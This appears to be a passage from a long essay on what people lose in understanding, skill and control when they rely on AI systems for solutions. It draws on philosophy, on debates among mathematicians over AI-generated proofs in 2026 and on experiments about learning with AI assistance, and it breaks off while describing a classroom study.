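# Understanding, purpose and control when people rely on AI for solutions

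## What do people hand over when they ask AI for a solution?

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to get finished solutions to problems they would once have worked through themselves or taken to a professional. They may ask for a diagnosis, a budget, a computer program or a reply to an awkward letter. Critics worry that people who stop working problems out lose understanding, skill and some of their sense of purpose. They also worry that people who get all their solutions from one source lose control over those solutions.

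Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a painful knee, and a scan has shown a worn joint. She types her symptoms and the scan report into a chatbot and asks what she should do. Within a minute, the chatbot recommends surgery, explains why and drafts a letter to a surgeon.

Her problem has at least five parts. The first is framing it. "My knee hurts" and "I can't walk to work any more" are different problems, and a bus pass could solve only the problem of getting to work. The second is finding the options, which for a worn knee include exercise, weight loss, painkillers, injections and surgery. The third is judging them, which means weighing months of recovery against years of easier walking. Fourth, someone has to act. The fifth is learning from the result, such as noticing whether three months of exercises made the stairs easier, and remembering it the next time a joint hurts.

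Patients have always handed over some of this. Nobody operates on her own knee. But a patient who sees a doctor usually does part of the framing and judging herself, if only because the doctor asks what bothers her most. "What should I do?", typed into a chatbot, can hand over the framing, the options and the judging in one go, and she may not notice that there was any framing to do. (A chatbot can ask what bothers her too. Whether it does depends on its makers and on how she puts the question.)

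The forum post *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* puts framing problems first among the skills that heavy use of AI might wear away. Its example is a software architect with a slow system who asks why the delay is growing and whether it points to a deeper design flaw, rather than how to speed up one function. The post warns that people who let AI suggest the problem may end up tackling only problems that AI can easily frame. This is a conjecture, since the post contains no measurements. It is plausible because a person who accepts the wrong framing still gets an answer, which may be correct for the problem as framed.

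### The terms

A solution provider is any person, firm or AI system that supplies an answer, plan or finished piece of work to someone who asked for it. Surgeons and chatbots are both solution providers. Delegation is having a provider solve a problem instead of solving it oneself. A person can also delegate only part of a problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research directions that bear on whether humanity survives advanced AI, uses "delegation" in much the same way, for people giving one or more AI systems responsibility for a task.

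Understanding means grasping why a solution works. A person who understands a solution can explain it, challenge it and adapt it to a new case. If the woman understands why surgery suits her knee, she can say why it might not suit her brother's. Critch and Krueger use "comprehension" to mean something different, the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The woman could understand her treatment very well without knowing how the chatbot arrived at it, and an engineer who built the chatbot might not understand her treatment.

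Growth is the lasting gain in skill, judgement or character that comes from working on a problem. People can grow even if they never solve the problem, so growth can occur where there is no solution to understand.

Control is the ability to set one's own goals, reliably reach them, and change them later. In much of the literature on AI, the word means something larger. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gathered more than thirty published definitions of the "control problem" and related terms, many of them about restraining machines more capable than people. For Critch and Krueger, control is the ability to retain or regain command of a situation involving an AI system, if necessary by shutting it down. The woman with the bad knee has that kind of control because she can close the app, but she may still lack control over her treatment if she then has nobody else to ask.

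Locus of control, a term from psychology, is a person's belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions or on outside forces. People often use it loosely to mean where power actually lies, but a person can have more or less control than they believe. If the app asks the woman to confirm every step, she may feel entirely in charge even though the company behind it decides which treatments appear on her list. Another patient may feel helpless even though a good clinic nearby would see him. A questionnaire about how much in charge people feel therefore cannot show how much control they have.

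### The two arguments

The first argument starts from delegation and ends with a loss to the person who delegates.

1. People increasingly delegate to AI systems problems that they would otherwise have worked on. (Empirical)
2. People who delegate a problem get less practice in the skills that solving it would have used. (Empirical)
3. With less practice, they understand less and grow less. (Empirical)
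4. Working on problems of their own gives people a purpose, and delegation takes some of that work away. (Empirical)
5. Understanding, growth and purpose have a worth that correct answers and saved time do not replace. (Value)

It follows that delegation to AI costs people something that good answers do not make up for.

A reader can accept the first four premises but not the fifth, because the woman wanted to walk to work and never asked to learn orthopaedics. Premise 2 also needs care, because people who save time on one problem may spend it on another. A commenter on the forum post argued that new technology makes some skills less valuable and others more so, and said that working with an error-prone AI had given them more practice at spotting failures. The post's author agreed but expected the practice to fade as errors became rare. The loss in premise 3 must therefore exceed whatever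 people learn from using the tool, and only evidence can show whether it does.

The second argument concerns power over solutions, and it would matter even to someone with no interest in growth.

1. People come to rely on a single provider for their solutions. (Empirical)
2. People who rely on a single provider cannot compare its solutions with anyone else's, and cannot leave it without going without. (Empirical)
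3. People who can neither compare nor leave lose control, because they cannot tell when a solution serves someone else's goals and can do little about it when they can tell. (Empirical, given the definition of control)
4. Only independent providers, meaning providers whose interests and errors do not have a common source, allow a real comparison and a real way out. (Empirical)
5. AI providers alone are not independent enough of one another, so some of the providers must be human. (Empirical)
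6. People ought to keep control over the solutions they live by. (Value)

It follows that people ought to have several independent providers to turn to, humans among them.

The case for human providers depends entirely on premise 5. If AI systems from rival firms turn out to be independent enough, the argument only supports using more than one of them. Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Critch and Krueger expect that once one powerful AI system exists, other groups will have strong reasons to reproduce its abilities, so a single provider would not remain the only one for long. But they also expect its creators to sell copies of it, and a customer who consults many copies of one system can get the same mistake from all of them.

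The arguments are connected at one point. A patient who understands her condition can check a recommendation herself, so she has less need of a second provider. Without that understanding, she may collect two conflicting recommendations and have no way to choose between them. If the first argument is right that delegation erodes understanding, people need independent providers more but can make less use of them. Otherwise, control and growth are separate. Someone with four independent advisers who each hand over a finished plan has plenty of control but hardly any growth. A student who has learned everything from one excellent AI tutor has grown a great deal but is still stuck if the company triples the price.

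### Earlier versions of the worry

Most of the first argument is far older than computers. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as a remedy for poor memory. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memory, and that they will read widely without instruction and seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant. His reply, like the first argument, moves from delegation to lost practice to lost understanding. Socrates then adds a second complaint, that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words again. This doesn't apply to a chatbot, which will explain its recommendation as often as the patient likes. The complaint about practice still does, because she has to want the explanation and do something with it.

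John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defence of the value premise. Mill gave three reasons for not simply deferring to custom, the habit of doing things because others do them. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, their conclusions may be sound but not suit this particular person. Third, even when a custom is sound and suitable, following it merely as custom exercises none of the faculties that distinguish a human being, which like muscles are "improved only by being used". An AI system that draws on an enormous record of experience and fits its advice to the individual could, at its best, address the first two reasons, but not the third.

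Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, try lawsuits and say prayers. He thought that exchanging even the imperfect people of his day for such machines would be a considerable loss, because it matters what kind of people do the work as well as what work they do. This is a claim about worth, so no experiment could refute it. Mill also thought it absurd to live as if nobody had known anything before, and asked only that a mature person interpret that inherited experience for himself. He would presumably be satisfied with a patient who works out whether a recommendation fits her life before following it.

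E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) extends the loss from one person to a whole society. People live underground, and one Machine supplies everything they need. Its builders left full directions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a worker knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole. When the Machine fails, no one can mend it and people have nowhere else to go. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it includes both arguments, that people lose understanding and that they come to depend on a single provider they cannot leave.

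The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the social version of this loss "intellectual debt". Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, wrote that machine learning at its best produces answers that are consistently right but impossible to see into, and that people take on this debt when they accept the answers without looking for the theory behind them. The debt can be worth taking on. In a later version of the essay, Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, gave the example of aspirin, which chemists discovered in the late nineteenth century and people used for decades before scientists could explain it in the late twentieth. Zittrain's concern is that AI makes such debts pile up quickly, and across society as a whole. The woman with the bad knee may not know why her treatment works, but her surgeon probably does, whereas with intellectual debt no expert can explain the answer. Philosophers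 call reliance on knowledge that people cannot check "epistemic dependence", and they dispute how much it matters.

Critch and Krueger brought the idea into research on catastrophic risk as "human enfeeblement", a loss of bodily or mental strength that people suffer because AI systems help them or interfere with them. They mainly feared that weakened people would mismanage the dangerous technologies earlier generations had left them. They proposed that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills to detect a widespread decline. They also noted that much of the existing research on how technology affects health was observational rather than experimental, which made it a weak basis for policy.

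### How much people delegate now

In late September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven worldwide if each user is a different person. The figure covers every kind of use, from asking a chatbot for a quiz on French verbs to having it write an essay, so it gives an idea of how many people the two arguments might concern but little idea of how much they delegate.

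A second figure comes closer to measuring delegation in the strict sense. It concerns agents, AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which also notes that the mix of tasks changed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

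Agent use at the same laboratory suggests which parts of a problem skilled people hand over first. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August 2026, the use of agents grew across stages of the work, including writing code and running experiments, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says that people choose the research goals, pick out the ideas and results worth following up, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. In the terms of the knee example, the researchers had delegated much of the acting and kept most of the framing and judging. However, these experts learned their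 trade largely without agents, and a patient or a first-year student may well divide the work differently.

People may not always be the ones who supply the ideas. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI still complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

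## Is a correct answer enough if nobody understands it?

When an AI agent finishes a research task, a laboratory can get a correct result that nobody there can explain. According to the argument about lost understanding, this is a loss. Many people would disagree, because they only wanted a correct result. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether understanding has any value beyond the knowledge that comes with it. The question became urgent for mathematicians in 2026, because AI systems began to produce proofs faster than anyone could study them.

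### What an answer passes on

Most of what people know comes from testimony, which is what philosophers call learning something because someone else says so. A child in Norway who reads in an atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia knows it just as well as someone who lives there. But many philosophers who study knowledge think that understanding doesn't get passed on this way.

Duncan Pritchard, in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), imagined a father telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The woman with the bad knee may be in the same position. If the chatbot tells her that she needs surgery because her cartilage has worn away, she knows the reason for the recommendation but may have no idea whether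 it would apply to her brother.

Pritchard sees understanding as an achievement, a success that people owe to their own ability, which gives it a value of its own. Knowledge often isn't an achievement. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station learns it, but most of the credit belongs to the stranger. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), stressed the connections between facts. A person can know a hundred separate facts about a war, but to understand it they must grasp which events led to which others.

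In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills described understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would be true in a slightly different case. In an earlier paper on ethics, Hills imagined Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told her so. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't say why, and she would have to ask the friend whether wearing leather is wrong too.

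In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd replied that testimony does pass on understanding in easy cases. Someone who asks why the bank is shut and hears that it is a public holiday understands at once, because they already know how public holidays work. An electrician who heard "faulty wiring" would understand the fire just as quickly. The father could also explain to his son, as teachers do, that a damaged wire gets hot and can set wood alight. Hills can accept all of this, since following an explanation is one of the abilities on her list, but the boy still has to put the pieces together himself.

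The reply matters for AI because a chatbot can explain as well as answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) expects AI systems to adapt their teaching to each learner and open specialised subjects to more people. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) raises concerns about delegation but also accepts that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. So a person who asks an AI system for a solution can still come to understand it if the system can explain it and the person works through the explanation, though some very useful systems cannot explain their solutions.

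### Relying on experts and relying on machines

People constantly rely on things they don't understand, and John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they are right to. One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many could not have checked the work of colleagues in other specialities. Hardwig's principle was that someone with good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to believe it. People who insist on working everything out for themselves will often end up with worse beliefs, so thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Hardwig recognised that this leaves an awkward choice about the physicists: either each of them knows the result without having most of the evidence, or only the group knows it.

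Hardwig wrote about depending on human experts. On a widespread view, such dependence is reasonable because it rests on trust between people who can answer for what they say. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this view can't cover opaque AI systems, whose inner workings people cannot make sense of. An AI system is not an agent that can answer for anything, so scientists who depend on one cannot properly trust it.

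*Of opaque oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) replies that scientists need the system to be reliable here but don't need to trust it. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. In 2020 the organisers of a long-running contest did this with proteins whose shapes nobody had yet published, and most of the predictions came very close. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on the system if trustworthy researchers have tested it this way and found it reliable for the task. On this view, people still have to trust one another, but nobody needs to understand how the system reaches its answers.

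Other philosophers agree that opaque systems can supply knowledge but disagree about how far philosophy has to change to allow it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can follow from established scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It rejects the third. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind such systems, but argues that their grounds for doing so are philosophically new.

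Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the "track-record" argument for relying completely on a good AI system: if the system is right more often than its user, a user who mixes in their own reasoning will tend to make the answers less accurate. Philosophers first made this argument about human authorities. Lange does not accept its conclusion that users should drop their own reasons. One objection is that human experts, even when they keep their reasons to themselves, think in ways that others in the field can partly reconstruct, whereas a doctor who follows an opaque system may have no idea which features of a scan it weighed most heavily.

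Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point about whole communities. A patient who relies on a surgeon may lack understanding, but the surgeon has it, and other people can question the surgeon and hold them to account. If everyone relies on an AI system whose output no human understands, nobody in the community has that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, as Ortmann says, but hold that science also aims at understanding for its own sake. Their view is largely compatible with Ortmann's account of when to rely on AI, and anyone who thinks science is only for making reliable predictions can accept that account without adding understanding as a further aim.

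Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out that the AI system itself could be the one that understands. But they argue that science serves human ends, and that understanding which stays inside a machine doesn't let people explain, predict or contest anything. Much of this follows from their definition of the aim of science as *human* understanding. The more practical part of their answer concerns understanding that cannot pass from the system to people. The case would be different if the system could teach what it had found, because the gap would last only until somebody learned it.

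### What a community needs to keep

Heidari and Mohseni begin by imagining an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains why. They think most people would use it, and should. To make their own case as hard as possible, they assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort. Under that assumption, nobody can defend human understanding just by pointing to the mistakes AI makes today.

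Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, the method behind it and its limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it when necessary. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep using its skills without depending wholly on one AI system. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which patients should have knee surgery. Its surgeons may comprehend every recommendation because the system explains them clearly. But they may have lost the habit of spotting a bad one, and they may be unable to choose patients themselves if the supplier withdraws the system. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to survive fairly often, but think heavy reliance on AI weakens the other two abilities more easily.

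They also give three reasons to care about understanding. First, they follow Pritchard and Kvanvig in holding that understanding is valuable in itself. The second reason is instrumental, because a system that is accurate now may not stay accurate in a new field, and it may not pursue its users' goals. If only AI systems can check AI systems, people have no independent way to find out. The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

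Heidari and Mohseni admit that the instrumental reason would lose much of its force if people could confirm independently that AI systems were reliable and aligned with their aims. The other two reasons would be as strong as before. But a person who sees nothing special in understanding can dismiss the intrinsic reason, along with Mill's regret about the automatons. Self-determination is harder to dismiss, though it seems to require only that enough people understand enough to argue about a decision, which is much less than understanding every result.

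Understanding also takes money and time that could go to finding new cures. Doctors have often used treatments without waiting to understand them. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an AI-found treatment as soon as trials showed that it worked, while researchers kept looking for the reason. They concede that those researchers could still have been looking for another treatment instead.

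Another objection is that science regularly loses understanding without harm. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left humans to judge the result, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle, including the criticism that would catch its errors. The reply is convincing about statistics software, whose designers know exactly what it computes. It is less convincing as a prediction about AI, since people may keep studying what AI finds. Whether they will is a large part of the current debate among mathematicians.

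### Proof before AI

Mathematics is a good test case because mathematicians can be surer of a proof than doctors can be of a treatment. Once they know a theorem is true, they can ask what else they wanted from the proof.

Mathematicians first had to ask this about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed, for every arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest. This contradiction proved the theorem, but the computer had run for more than a thousand hours, and no person could go through all of its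 checks.

Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then begins to announce results too long for anyone to check, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" had the same form. People might have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians had to trust Simon, but those reasons would come from experience, like a physicist's reasons to trust an instrument.

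In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that another program, a proof checker, confirmed step by step. That left very little room to doubt the theorem, but it still gave no short explanation of why four colours are enough. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, had already argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians were uneasy about the computer proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. Thurston wrote that mathematicians' success depends on "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) considers that line as relevant now as it was then.

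As a young man, Thurston quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he would leave little to prove. He had published results without passing on enough of the thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others learn his way of thinking, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own. The two subjects would have differed in this way even if every theorem in both was correct. Thurston was also only one person, and other mathematicians could ask him to explain his thinking.

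### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Whether a smooth flow can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer has checked the proof.

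A proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program, called a proof checker, to confirm by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Beyond that, the result no longer depends on anyone's reputation or care. But a mathematician could read every line of such a proof and learn only that the result holds. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to hearing the result from a reliable source, which leaves the mathematician in roughly the same position as Pritchard's boy with the wiring.

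They therefore distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that people or programs have checked by methods the community accepts, such as repeating an experiment or running a proof checker. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. If AI systems verify results faster than people can understand them, the share of verified findings that are understood will shrink even as the total grows. They base their test for when researchers may delegate a task on the same distinction.

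The Navier–Stokes solution is an intermediate case. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that mathematicians and AI models produced it together, using a strategy similar to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had proposed. So some people understood the general approach before the proof existed, much as Appel and Haken understood their plan before they ran the computer. A proof whose strategy no human had thought of would be a harder case. The society celebrated the result but worried that OpenAI had used an internal model that other mathematicians could not try.

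In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published three days after the announcement, Tao (2026) shared a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies now use such problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that producing so many true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

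In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, which became the essay that quotes Thurston, Tao explains more carefully why the link might break. Mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories and training students. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure overall progress. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An AI company can aim directly at solving problems and succeed without making progress on the other goals.

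Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. He starts with "solve as many problems as possible", but that goal encourages wrong proofs, so he adds that someone must verify them. A correct proof can still be incomprehensible, so he also asks for clear communication. Even a clear paper may have no readers, so other mathematicians must digest the result and use it. Finally, someone has to work the important results into the standard theory of the subject, often with a better proof than the original. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and the most valuable, partly because many applications become possible only after it. Mathematicians therefore have a practical reason to want understanding even when they have no doubt about the proof.

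Tao reports that a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has yet offered to check the proof and vouch for it, and in several cases the people who submitted it said they weren't qualified to do so. Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He says a proof that no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

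Tao expects AI to get better at writing, which might help, but he also thinks a proof can be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. Tao is a very gifted reader, though, and plenty of students have struggled through a badly written paper and learned little. Still, his experience fits Hills's point that readers need more than an explanation to understand something.

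Mathematicians had begun to organise before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, describes proof as giving both certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the wider understanding of the field. It also holds that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof, and that credit and responsibility belong to humans. It suggests that journals and societies might require a human description of the central argument in any result produced with automated tools. This requirement is a milder version of the idea in Tao's talk, and editors could check that it is met.

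### The case for welcoming the proofs

Some mathematicians think the alarm is misplaced. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, and thinks this may make them consider more carefully what is worth understanding.

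Nguyen also compares hard proofs to finding longitude at sea. That took great ingenuity until atomic clocks and satellite navigation made it easy, and nobody misses the old skill. But engineers understand how satellite navigation works, so in this case understanding moved from one group of people to another. The classification of finite simple groups supports Nguyen better, because understanding of it really is scattered. Even so, it is scattered among people, which Heidari and Mohseni count as collective understanding.

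If mathematicians do come to understand a result, a verified proof could help them do so sooner. They would know that the theorem was true, so they would not waste years looking for a counterexample, and they would have a complete argument to study. The process can still be slow. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, a team of four mathematicians had cut the list of arrangements to 633, but still needed a computer to check them. The work also needs mathematicians, and most of the young ones surveyed in Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

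AI may not leave the interpreting to humans, either. In July 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A good definition often makes a difficult subject understandable, so such systems might be excellent teachers, but mathematicians might then have less reason to look for good definitions themselves.

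The deeper disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thinks that people who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should be glad to have more of them. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, takes nearly the opposite view, defining mathematics as a human practice that would be dead as soon as humans stopped doing it, even if machines kept proving theorems. No proof could settle this, and Nguyen can reasonably say that a useful truth is useful no matter who understands it. But a mathematician who wants to extend a method to a new problem needs either to understand the method or to have an AI system that will extend it too.

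M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they wasted a chance to demand reform. Universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, and Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. Tao does call for reform in his essay. He wants to give more prestige to the people who explain, referee and organise results, and less to whoever proves them first. If mathematicians made that change, they would probably take the time to understand more of the AI proofs.

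Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems to gain understanding and those who, like him, want understanding so that they can solve problems. He did not want to tell the problem solvers that their temperament was wrong.

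Gowers did agree that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. He wrote out the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those, and noticed that these second differences rose by equal steps. He never got near a proof, but when his teachers covered sequences of differences some years later, he understood them much better because of the hours he had spent playing with them.

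## Does relying on AI make people less able to solve problems themselves?

When Gowers was 11, nobody could show him a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because none was known. A child today can use AI to get the answer to almost any school problem in seconds. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether people learn less this way. Typically, some people work on problems with an AI system, others work without one, and then everyone takes a test without AI.

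People have to be tested without AI, because good work is no longer evidence that the person who handed it in has learned anything. Yan and Gašević (2026) propose a theory of learning with AI, *Agentivism*, in which something counts as learned only if people can later explain it, adapt it or apply it with less help.

A low score on such a test can have several causes. People may do badly for a few minutes because the AI has just been taken away. They may never have learned what others picked up by practising. Or they may have lost a skill they used to have. A new nurse who never learned to calculate a dose and a veteran who has forgotten how would fail the same test, and people use the word "deskilling" for both. So far, there is good evidence for the short-term drop, fairly good evidence that people fail to learn when the AI simply supplies answers, and weak evidence that people lose skills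 they already had.

### When the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on the short-term drop, three studies with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, 354 Americans from an online research platform worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them to have an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

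The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people were given reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table shows the share of the last three problems that people solved and the share they skipped, after the researchers excluded some participants.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (no AI) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (no AI) |
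|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, better design | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People without AI who couldn't do fractions failed this check, but people in the AI group could pass it by copying the answers. Together with a test of attention, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept more people who were already bad at fractions, so it would have done worse on the last three problems even if the AI had had no effect.

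In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, this time about an eighth of each group. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions to the easy problems and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up by chance only about once in fifty experiments.

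Luck alone would produce a gap in skipped problems as large as the second experiment's about one time in four, so that experiment doesn't show that people gave up more. They did give up more in the reading experiment, although it was the smallest of the three. The researchers also counted any answer within five seconds as a skip there, since nobody could have read the text that fast. The evidence that AI makes people less persistent therefore comes mostly from the reading experiment and the first experiment, whose groups were unequal.

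It is also unclear how much of the drop was a loss of ability. Before the last three problems, the people without AI had practised on a dozen others and seen the correct solution after every mistake, while many people in the AI group had hardly practised. The gap may show that the group without AI had warmed up, rather than that the AI group had got worse. This matters little to the argument about lost understanding, which predicts lost practice. But people can easily make up for a missed warm-up, and nobody tested the participants again an hour or a day later to see whether the gap lasted.

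Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner. Ordinary effort may feel slow to people who have just had answers in seconds, and people who never struggle may not find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. A simpler one is that participants paid a flat fee of two or three dollars saw little point in doing themselves what a machine had been doing for them a minute earlier.

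### Skills that people never learn

School lessons are closer to ordinary learning than 15 minutes on a research platform. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, the students covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. The second had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The third had the same chatbot with instructions meant to protect learning.

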